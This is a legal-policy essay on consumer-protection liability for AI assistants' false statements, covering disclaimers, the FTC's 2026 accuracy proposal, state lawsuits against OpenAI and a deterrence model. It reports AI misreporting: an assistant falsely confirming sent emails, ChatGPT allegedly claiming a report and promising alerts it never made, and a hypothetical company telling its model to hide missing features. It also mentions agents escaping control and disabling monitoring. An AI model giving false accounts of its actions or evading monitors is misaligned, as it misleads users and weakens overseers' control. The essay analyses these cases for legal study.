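| Mistral | Help page, before its commitments | Explanation of hallucinations |

All of these warnings concern the accuracy of answers in general. None identifies a feature the product lacks or warns users that the assistant may be wrong about its own abilities.

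DeepSeek went furthest, stating in its terms that its output "should not be the basis for your further actions or inactions". If the email company adopted that clause, its subscriber could not rely on a confirmation to decide whether to write to her client, although that is a confirmation's main purpose. A court would probably give little weight to a term that contradicts the normal use of the product.

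### Three places to put a disclaimer

To prevent deception under American law, a disclaimer has to appear where consumers will notice it before they act, use words they understand, and not contradict the main claim. The FTC's guide to online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), explains that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one, so the company has to change the false claim itself. In 2026 the FTC proposed a disclosure standard for AI accuracy, which the next section examines.

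A warning about errors is weakest in the terms of service, because hardly anyone reads them before using an assistant. In *Cyberspace.com*, even small print on the back of the same sheet of paper was not enough to prevent a finding of deception. The terms might still help the company in a private suit by limiting damages or requiring arbitration.

A line under the chat box is much better placed because it is on the screen when the false answer appears, and the user doesn't have to click on anything to see it. But its value depends on the wording. "This assistant drafts emails but cannot send them" takes up no more room than "This assistant can make mistakes", and it gives the subscriber the information they need.

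Even the specific notice would leave a problem if the assistant then claimed to have sent an email, because the claim would contradict the notice, as Emilie's did on Character.AI. Some users would assume that the company had added the feature and forgotten to update the notice. The company would have a far better defence than with a general notice, but it would be safer to stop the false confirmations as well.

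A warning attached to the false answer is best timed, because the user sees it just as she decides what to do next. DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers works this way. But "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy" is still a general warning that would appear beside true and false answers alike. A warning that read "No email was sent" would be more useful. However, a company whose software can check the mail server before displaying this can also block the false answer, which would be better than showing its customer two contradictory statements.

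### Why "may make mistakes" does not reveal a missing feature

A general warning about errors suggests that they are scattered among mostly correct answers. This fairly describes many factual mistakes, but when an assistant lacks a feature, every claim it makes to have used that feature is false.

Suppose the subscriber takes the warning seriously and assumes that one confirmation in ten is wrong. She will still think there is a 90 percent chance that her email was sent, when the real chance is zero. If she asks "Are you sure?" and the assistant repeats that it sent the message, she may become more confident, because the chance of two wrong answers would be only 1 percent if the errors were independent. But both answers are wrong for the same reason, so asking ten more times would not help. Allan Brooks was in this position when he asked ChatGPT for proof of its report.

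The company could answer that its notice also advises users to check, and that the subscriber could have looked in her outbox. That argument is reasonable when checking takes a few seconds and an error would be serious. It is less convincing for a product whose selling point is that customers no longer have to manage their email, and it fails when the user, like Brooks, has no means of checking.

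General warnings have some value because they make it unreasonable to treat an assistant as infallible and probably defeat a claim that a company promised perfect accuracy.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments suggest that people trust language models too much by default, and that the wording of an answer affects how much they trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence.

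This favours warnings within the answer, provided they vary with the risk of error. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared ways of expressing doubt. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the system and improved their own accuracy, though some still followed wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A company can't get the same benefit by attaching "I'm not sure" to every answer, because users couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

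Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this trade-off more directly. They had 400 people answer logic or estimation questions alone, then see a model's advice and answer again. They tried three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer, which generally made people rely less on wrong advice but did not make them better overall at deciding when to rely on the model. Companies have some reason to resist adding more warnings if those warnings make people doubt good answers as much as bad ones.

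A label may even have the opposite of its intended effect. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to growing evidence that labels disclosing the use of AI can deepen users' trust. That evidence covers notices that a system is AI but not notices that it makes errors, so it is only a reason for caution about lines such as DeepSeek's, which give both notices.

These experiments tested answers to questions, not false claims about a product's own features. A closer test would give people an email assistant that cannot send messages but claims to have sent one. Some participants would see no notice, some a general warning and some the line "This assistant drafts emails but cannot send them". The researchers would count how many people in each group checked the outbox or sent the message themselves. If most people who saw the general warning did neither, the company could hardly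 argue that the warning had corrected the false impression.

Warnings that a model generates itself can also disappear in later versions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the answers for disclaimers such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images. Models also became more accurate over this period, so fewer answers may have needed a warning. But a company that relies on its model to warn users, as Mistral partly did, would have to test for those warnings again with every new version, whereas a line built into the chat window stays until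 the company removes it.

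## The FTC's 2026 proposal: whether users are promised accuracy

A company that warns users its assistant makes mistakes can still make a more modest promise, that it designed the assistant to aim for the right answer. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that AI companies make this promise to their users, and that a company may violate section 5 if it secretly designs a model to pursue something else.

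In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order giving the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency took more than six months. The FTC (2026) announced its proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote and accepted comments until the end of the month. The Federal Register published it on 7 July as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026, 91 Fed. Reg. 41638). The Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have changed or finalized it since.

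A policy statement describes how an agency intends to enforce the law and does not bind companies. The FTC has no body of decided AI cases to summarize, whereas it had one for deception in 1983. TechFreedom noted in March 2026 that none of the agency's AI consumer protection cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits, even from its own administrative judge.

### From marketing to an implied promise

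According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency infers that such marketing, together with people's use of these products to solve problems, amounts to a representation that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". That representation is false if a company trains its model toward an undisclosed goal. The FTC's main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices".

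In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the FTC recognizes that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, or may ask for something inaccurate because it is entertaining. In one footnote, the agency exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. In another, it concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

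Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the FTC's earlier AI cases, including the one against DoNotPay, mostly concerned false claims about capabilities. Under the proposal, a company could be liable for using even a very capable model to pursue a goal its users did not know about.

### Hallucinations and deliberate design

The FTC distinguishes this kind of steering from hallucinations. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, a wrong answer caused by a model's technical or resource limits does not by itself raise a section 5 problem. On that view, an isolated false "Done, I've sent it" would not be a violation. But the FTC was writing about wrong answers in general, and a company that sells an email tool promises something more specific than to aim for accuracy.

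A company also has a weaker excuse for hallucinations once it has advertised how rare they are. The FTC reaffirmed the substantiation rule in the proposal. If the email company wrote on its website that false confirmations "almost never happen" but had never counted them, the claim would be unsubstantiated even if the errors were innocent. Texas pursued Pieces over its advertised hallucination rate, not over the hallucinations.

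Some false self-descriptions are deliberately designed. Suppose the email company finds that people cancel when they learn that its assistant can't send messages, so it instructs the model to imply that it can. A user who asks about the feature wants to know what the product does, but the company has steered the answer toward keeping her subscription. The FTC considers motive irrelevant, whether the company wants profit, influence over public opinion or compliance with a state law, so the theory fits this case at least as well as the political ones the agency had in mind.

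A false confirmation that results from training on users' ratings is harder to classify. Nobody chose the falsehood, so it resembles an ordinary hallucination. But if the company finds the pattern in testing and keeps the training method because satisfaction scores are high, it has arguably chosen satisfaction over accuracy. Sayyed wants the FTC to extend its exemption for hallucinations to ordinary training that balances several objectives, which might protect the company even then.

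A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other goal, but a notice buried in the terms of service would not suffice, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), and the more a notice contradicts what users otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that boilerplate is unlikely to work. "This assistant can make mistakes" would fail because it doesn't tell users that the company chose to have the assistant mislead them. The email company would have to print something like "We have told this assistant to hide its missing features". No company would do that, so in practice the standard would push the email company to drop the instruction.

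### The case for the proposal

The proposal's supporters can argue that a hidden design goal is a fact only the company knows. A user who can easily look up the capital of Mongolia can't tell from a product recommendation that the developer trained the model to favour a sponsor. The FTC would require companies to disclose unexpected goals but wouldn't forbid any, and it already tells search engines to label paid results. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) oppose the proposal in *Comments of TechFreedom*, but even they accept that an assistant's product advice may be deceptive if a hidden financial interest shaped it. It makes little difference to the user whether the company misled her to make money or to promote a cause.

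The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, welcomed the proposal in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It cites Pew research in which users clicked on the sources in AI search summaries only 1 percent of the time, so few would notice a slanted source. It wants the FTC to go further and require labels on answers that rely on hostile governments' media. Its more useful suggestion for capability claims is that developers keep records of their data sources to support the accuracy they advertise. The FTC's order against Workado already requires similar records for test data.

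Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, rejects the proposal's central theory about ideology but considers much of its legal framework sound. He agrees that AI has no exemption from section 5, that motive is irrelevant, that buried disclaimers don't work and that hallucinations differ from deliberate steering. These points matter more than the ideology theory for capability misstatements. All but the last rest on older law, so they would survive if the FTC withdrew the proposal.

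### Whether anyone promised accuracy

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, replies that the major providers never promised perfect accuracy. OpenAI has written that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and several companies tell users in their terms to check the answers. ICLE thinks these specific warnings outweigh vague slogans such as Grok's "truth-seeking", which it regards as close to puffery.

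Warnings about errors answer a stronger claim than the one the FTC makes. A weather service that warns viewers its forecasts may be wrong has not told them that it predicts more sunshine when a hotel chain asks it to. A company can warn users about errors and still promise to aim for accuracy, and it can keep that promise while making many mistakes.

Sayyed's objection is harder to answer because he doubts the industry as a whole made even the modest promise. The FTC combined slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI into one implied claim and attributed it to AI companies generally. He would require the agency to establish the claim separately for each company, under *Kraft*'s rules on implied claims.

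The FTC's main evidence about users is a report that, more than 90 percent of the time, they accept AI outputs without checking them. Sayyed points out that this may establish reliance but not what people expect about a model's training. Someone who assumes that the developer balanced accuracy against safety and tone might rely on the answers just as much. The figure is also uncertain, because the headline of the Forbes column the FTC cites refers to 91 percent of users rather than a percentage of the time.

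ICLE adds that competition punishes inaccurate products. For example, Google quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after public criticism of its ideologically charged false outputs. Sayyed notes that the FTC has long promised to look closely before bringing a case over inexpensive, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate. Both arguments work best for faults that people can see, such as the false outputs of Google's chatbot. Allan Brooks could not see whether OpenAI had received a report, so he had no reason to switch to a more honest competitor.

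A claim about a specific feature avoids most of this dispute. If the email company advertised that its assistant "sends your emails", the FTC could prove the claim false without inferring any promise about the model's aims.

### Whether correcting bias reduces accuracy

Civil rights and consumer groups object to the FTC's choice of examples. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations urge the agency to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center does the same in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* and accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address discrimination makes a system less accurate.

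The FTC's wording partly supports that reading. In a passage ICLE quotes, the agency imagines a company that pursues "equity" and keeps quiet about it to "hide the loss of accuracy" that such goals "necessitate". But pursuing equity doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 30 of every 100 qualified women and 10 of every 100 qualified men. If the developer reduces the figure for women to 10 without accepting more unqualified people, the tool becomes both fairer and more accurate. If the developer instead makes the tool accept unqualified women until men and women are accepted at the same rate, it becomes less accurate.

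Only the change that reduces accuracy fits the FTC's theory, and only if the company hides it. But the FTC has not explained how a company should distinguish the two kinds of change in less obvious cases, so a cautious company might avoid both. If it also stopped testing for differences between groups, it would have weaker support for any accuracy figure it advertised.

Sayyed also criticizes the examples because nearly all of them lean in the same political direction. An undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from her goal, yet the FTC exempts some refusals without evidence that users expect them. He would apply the same rule to every undisclosed goal and require evidence of what users expected in each case.

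The FTC further argues that section 5 displaces state laws that push companies into deception, and it names Colorado's revised AI Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. This argument looks weak. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, and an implied conflict generally exists only if a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from complying with section 5. Sayyed notes that, under the FTC's own disclosure standard, a company could comply with both by following Colorado's law and telling users how this affects its product. A court would probably give little weight to a claim of preemption in a non-binding statement. The theory also would not reach the state laws behind the Pieces and Siri cases, because those laws forbid deception.

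### The FTC as a judge of truth

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make a broader constitutional objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They argue that to enforce a promise of accuracy, the FTC would have to decide which answers are accurate, including those about politics and history. They compare this to the agency telling newspapers that they have implicitly promised the truth and must change their editing or print prominent disclaimers. A future FTC could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines.

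The groups also dispute that a language model has a neutral state that a company could depart from. A model that has only learned patterns in text is unsuitable for many practical tasks until developers train it further, so human choices shape every useful assistant.

The FTC could reply that it would only compare a company's promises with its internal records. If documents showed that a developer had trained a model to favour advertisers, the agency could prove the hidden goal without deciding whether any answer was true. Szóka and colleagues argue, however, that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. They are probably right on contested subjects, because the agency would need a view of the accurate answer before it could call a training goal a distortion. But it can check whether an email was sent without taking a view on politics. Sayyed would confine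 the theory to facts of this kind, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named.

### Advertisements, books and self-descriptions

The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech, and it doesn't protect commercial speech that misleads. The core of commercial speech is speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as an ordinary advertisement.

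With publishers, the FTC has usually challenged the advertising rather than the contents. Szóka and colleagues give the example of *Rodale Press* (1967), in which the agency objected to advertisements claiming that readers of a health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases, but not to statements in the book itself. An appeals court set the order aside in 1968 because the FTC had changed its theory during the case. In *FTC v. Agora Financial*, a court declined to assess the scientific support for a book's diabetes advice but found two misrepresentations in the book's advertising. Even an advertising slogan can be too closely tied to content for the FTC to challenge. In 2004, FTC chair Timothy Muris declined to act against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news".

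An assistant's claim about itself is hard to categorize because it appears inside the product, like the diabetes advice, but describes the product, like an advertisement. Szóka and colleagues consider AI answers in general to be non-commercial. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would let the FTC police marketing claims but not the substance of what AI systems generate, and an assistant's description of itself can be both.

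*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) offers a more useful test. The Supreme Court considered informational pamphlets that a contraceptive manufacturer wanted to mail to the public. The pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. None of these facts was enough by itself, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech.

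Under this test, ChatGPT's advice that Brooks upgrade his subscription looks commercial, because it recommended an OpenAI product. "Yes, I can send emails" also looks commercial when a prospective customer asks, since a salesperson would otherwise answer that question. "Done, I've sent it" is less clearly commercial, because the subscriber has already paid and the sentence works more like a receipt than an advertisement. But a court would probably treat that false statement as commercial too. The *Agora* court left the diabetes advice alone partly because the publisher was selling a book and not a medical product or service, whereas the email company sells the service its assistant describes.

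The claim "I have no political bias" would be much harder to police, for the reason Muris gave. The FTC could not test it without examining the model's answers about politics.

Szóka and colleagues also use *Bolger* to argue that the FTC is wrong to call motive irrelevant, because speech is not commercial without an economic motive. This argument confuses two kinds of motive. A company's reason for misleading a customer does not affect liability under section 5, but whether it was selling something may affect how much protection its speech receives. The email company has an economic motive because it sells subscriptions, whatever led its model to produce the false confirmation.

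If a court classified the false receipt as non-commercial, the FTC would have to prove more. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court protected a man who falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor, and refused to recognize a general First Amendment exception for false statements. Governments can still punish fraud, but ICLE stresses that falsity alone does not establish it. The FTC would probably have to show that the company knew about the false confirmations and let them continue. The classification therefore matters most for errors that a company had not noticed.

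A company that claims First Amendment protection for its assistant's words will have a harder time denying that those words are its own. Szóka and colleagues write that when AI systems answer questions, their developers are the ones speaking. That argument helps a company resist government control of its assistant's answers, but a customer in Moffatt's position could cite it against the company. The company could instead rely on users' separate right to receive information, which Public Knowledge and its co-signers emphasize, but a subscriber has little interest in receiving a false report about her own email.

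The disclosure standard raises a separate First Amendment problem, because the First Amendment limits what the government can compel businesses to say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. A statement such as "This assistant drafts emails but cannot send them" easily qualifies. Sayyed warns that the FTC would have a weaker legal case if it made a company describe its design as putting ideology ahead of users' goals, since the company may sincerely dispute that description.

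## The state lawsuits against OpenAI: safety as an advertised feature

The FTC's proposal relies on an implied promise of accuracy, which AI companies can plausibly deny making. OpenAI would find it harder to deny promising safety, because it has said publicly that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". On 1 June 2026, Florida sued over that statement and others. On 14 October, eight more states accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and in November California sued over the company's statements about controlling its AI agents. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these statements is deceptive, so the claims described below are allegations.

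### The suits and the laws behind them

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Four of the counts are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that law, an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, "to the consumer's detriment", which is close to the federal test.

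Florida is seeking a permanent injunction, damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state can seek penalties without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of a million Florida users, the theoretical maximum would be $10 billion.

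On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the motion as under deliberation.

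In October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

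Nebraska is suing OpenAI under its Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Texas later brought a consumer protection suit against OpenAI and Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

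### Which statements a court could test

Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, adequately tested and able to carry out complex tasks. The statements it quotes range from measurable claims to slogans:

| Statement | Where it appeared | How a court could test it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn | Compare teenagers' accounts with adults' |
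| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | OpenAI's blog, July 2025 | Examine the test data |
| ChatGPT's research tool "produces cited, structured outputs" | OpenAI's help pages | Check a sample of its reports |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's safety page | No obvious test |
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman's promotion of the model | No obvious test of the slogan alone |

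The claim that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery. Florida makes a more concrete allegation, that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but provided only 1 to 2 percent. Computing records could settle that, but the state would also have to explain why the shortfall mattered to people choosing a chatbot. Its figures come from a *New Yorker* article, and it claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements, pleading everything else on "information and belief".

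Altman's slogan is almost identical to "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed considers puffery. As with DoNotPay's "robot lawyer", the surrounding advertising could turn the slogan into a factual claim. Florida describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnoses crop problems, and social media posts that promote it for managing healthcare. According to the state, these advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to the notice under the chat box, but new users see it only after the advertising has persuaded them to try ChatGPT.

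The data science claim is the most precise, but Florida offers no evidence that it is wrong. The state cites a study in which AI assistants made errors on about 45 percent of questions about the news, and cases in which courts fined lawyers for citing invented decisions. ChatGPT could beat people at data science and still make these kinds of errors, and the 45 percent figure combines several companies' chatbots. Florida has a better argument if it relies on the net impression of all the advertising, which might lead a reasonable consumer to expect ChatGPT to be reliable in general.

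### Whether ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default"

The claim about teenagers is also central to Florida's fraud count. "Helps" means improvement, not complete safety, so a single tragedy does not disprove the claim, just as a death in a car does not prove that seat belts don't help. "By default" is a stronger promise because it suggests that the protection works without a parent doing anything.

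Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in limited situations. If so, a 14-year-old using ChatGPT without an account may get no protection based on age. OpenAI could answer that some protections do not depend on parents. In its October statement, it mentioned "age-appropriate model protections" alongside parental controls.

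Testers could settle much of this by opening accounts as 14-year-olds and as adults, linking only some of the teenage accounts to a parent, and holding the same conversations about self-harm and drugs on every account. They should also try ChatGPT without an account. If ChatGPT gave the unlinked teenage accounts as many dangerous answers as it gave the adult accounts, the claim would be false.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did part of this test by posing as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. But the group published its results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so they are weak evidence about the protections OpenAI advertised afterwards. The death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which Florida describes at length, also came before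 those controls. Such cases are better evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger and should have warned users.

OpenAI's own test results would probably matter most. If its tests before the LinkedIn post had shown that the protections worked in short chats but often failed in long ones, the company would have had support for a claim about short chats but evidence against a general claim that teenagers are safer by default. If it had run no tests, a regulator could challenge the claim as unsubstantiated. Florida has not quoted any such internal results and may need to obtain OpenAI's records through the lawsuit.

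In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, though "no system can be perfect". It mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and said it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails, in August 2026. OpenAI wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

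Newer protections give OpenAI a reasonable argument against an injunction, because an injunction governs future conduct, but they are less useful against penalties for earlier advertising. Comparisons with rivals do little to show that a claim about ChatGPT was true, although a court might consider them when deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

### What OpenAI said about safety testing

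Florida alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o, the model Allan Brooks later used, instead of the months needed, so that it could launch the model a day before a rival Google model. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. The state also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, as admitting that the process was "squeezed".

A rushed test may be careless, but it makes a public statement false only if the statement described OpenAI's testing. Florida relies on the company's Preparedness Framework, a published policy on evaluating dangerous abilities. The state says the framework required extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was not a high-risk system, or that it completed the required tests despite the shorter schedule. Its risk classification and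 testing records should show whether either reply is correct.

### ChatGPT's own words

Most of Florida's deception count concerns marketing claims, but one item concerns ChatGPT's output. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as having human characteristics through the chatbot's use of "I", emotional language and other human-like features. This allegation treats ChatGPT's words as OpenAI's, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated a chatbot's words as Air Canada's.

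The word "I" is weak evidence of deception, since most adults know that software can use it. Florida argues that children may not understand the difference between a chatbot and a person, and that some people who know they are talking to a machine may still believe it is conscious. The second argument is more plausible when a chatbot describes itself as nearing sentience, as the state says ChatGPT did to Brooks.

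The complaint also describes a much more specific false statement. Citing a private lawsuit, Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would alert the authorities if he described imminent plans for suicide, and then did not. He died by suicide in 2025. The alleged promise resembles the one ChatGPT made to Brooks, but the consequences were far more serious. Yet Florida does not list this promise among the representations it calls deceptive.

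### California's count of incidents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The deception claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.

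According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The gap is suspicious, but whether it is deceptive depends on what OpenAI said about the 27 incidents. If it presented them as a complete count, the statement was false or badly out of date. If it called them examples, or discovered the others later, it has a much better defence. OpenAI may also have used a broader definition of "incident" when answering investigators. Comparing a dated list of all the incidents with the public statements would resolve most of these questions.

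Bonta might also have to show why the missing incidents would matter to customers. OpenAI has said that the July attack did not affect customer data or how its products worked. A person who uses ChatGPT for recipes might therefore not care about the incidents, but a business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems would have good reason to care.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri calling the company's response "extensive and transparent". Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also objected that California appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection might justify rules covering all the labs, but it would not make an incomplete count accurate.

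### When a safety report becomes a marketing claim

AI companies publish safety policies, test results and reports on their models' known faults. These documents can count as representations to consumers even if the company never calls them advertisements. Like the pamphlets in *Bolger*, a safety report released with a new model describes a particular product and may help to sell it. A research paper about language models in general is much less like an advertisement.

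The same test result can also be accurate in a technical report and deceptive in an advertisement, because the two have different audiences. A specialist who reads that a model refused 99 percent of harmful requests on a named test will look for the kinds of requests and the length of the conversations, but a parent who sees "99 percent safe" in an advertisement will not.

Florida also uses OpenAI's documents as evidence that the company had known of the danger for years. It cites the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe input. In California, Bonta cites OpenAI's report that its agents could disable monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

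These lawsuits could discourage companies from publishing safety test results. Few consumers read technical reports, so an honest warning in one does little to correct a misleading advertisement, but the state can still use it to prove what the company knew. Regulators can also try to disprove a precise test result, which is nearly impossible to do with a slogan like "safety is core to our mission." A cautious lawyer might tell a company to keep the slogan and stop publishing the results, which would leave outside researchers with less information about dangerous models.

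Disclosing nothing is also legally risky. Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that kind of charge is easier to prove against a company that publishes nothing. California's complaint about the 27 incidents would be hard to bring against a company that had disclosed all 80. But a company that is choosing between partial disclosure and none might still decide to disclose nothing.

Legislators could reduce this problem without excusing false advertising. An accurate account of a fault is not deceptive, so voluntary disclosures hurt a company most in cases where it matters what the company knew, as it does for fraud and for Florida's penalties. A state could bar the use of these disclosures as proof of knowledge while still letting regulators challenge any false statements in them. American evidence law already has a similar rule for safety improvements made after an accident,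 so that companies are not afraid to make them.

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The agency's spokesperson declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official described the investigation as industry-wide.

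Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarizes reports by CBS and ABC that the FTC's investigation of the two companies began in the summer and covers possible unfair or deceptive acts. Neither CBS nor ABC identified the specific statements or conduct under investigation. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reported that the agency was expected to send its demands in the following weeks. METR's results could help investigators check what the companies told the public, so a request for its records would not by itself mean that the agency suspects METR of wrongdoing.

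If the FTC finds deception, it could seek an order against the false claims, but it usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of section 5. Florida can ask for penalties in its first case against OpenAI.

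## Whether liability would make models more honest

Florida's threat of penalties for a first offence could make OpenAI more careful about its advertising, and perhaps about what ChatGPT says. Whether liability has this effect depends mostly on how much the company earns from a false claim, how likely it is to lose a case, and how much it would then pay.

### When a false claim pays

A company that cares only about money benefits from a false claim when the claim earns more than the expected cost of liability. That is, G > p × L, where G is the gain from the claim, p is the chance of liability, and L is the total cost if the company is held liable.

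Suppose the email company advertises that its assistant sends messages, although it can only draft them. The claim attracts 10,000 extra subscribers, who pay $20 a month and stay for six months. They bring in $1.2 million and cost $200,000 to serve, so G is $1 million. If p is 10 percent, L must exceed $10 million to make the claim unprofitable. A 10 percent chance of having to refund the full $1.2 million would reduce the expected profit by only $120,000. Refunds alone would deter the company only if the chance of liability were above 83 percent.

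Delay weakens deterrence. If the company would pay three years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money until then, a $10 million payment would cost about $7.5 million in today's terms. L would have to exceed $13.3 million to offset the delay. A company's assets also limit what it can lose, as Air AI's mostly suspended judgment shows. If the email company had only $2 million, the claim would be profitable unless the chance of liability were above 50 percent, however large the penalty.

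DoNotPay settled for $193,000, and Apple's settlement fund came to less than $7 per phone. These amounts look small, but the settlements do not show how much the disputed advertising earned, so it is hard to say whether either company made more from the advertising than it paid to settle.

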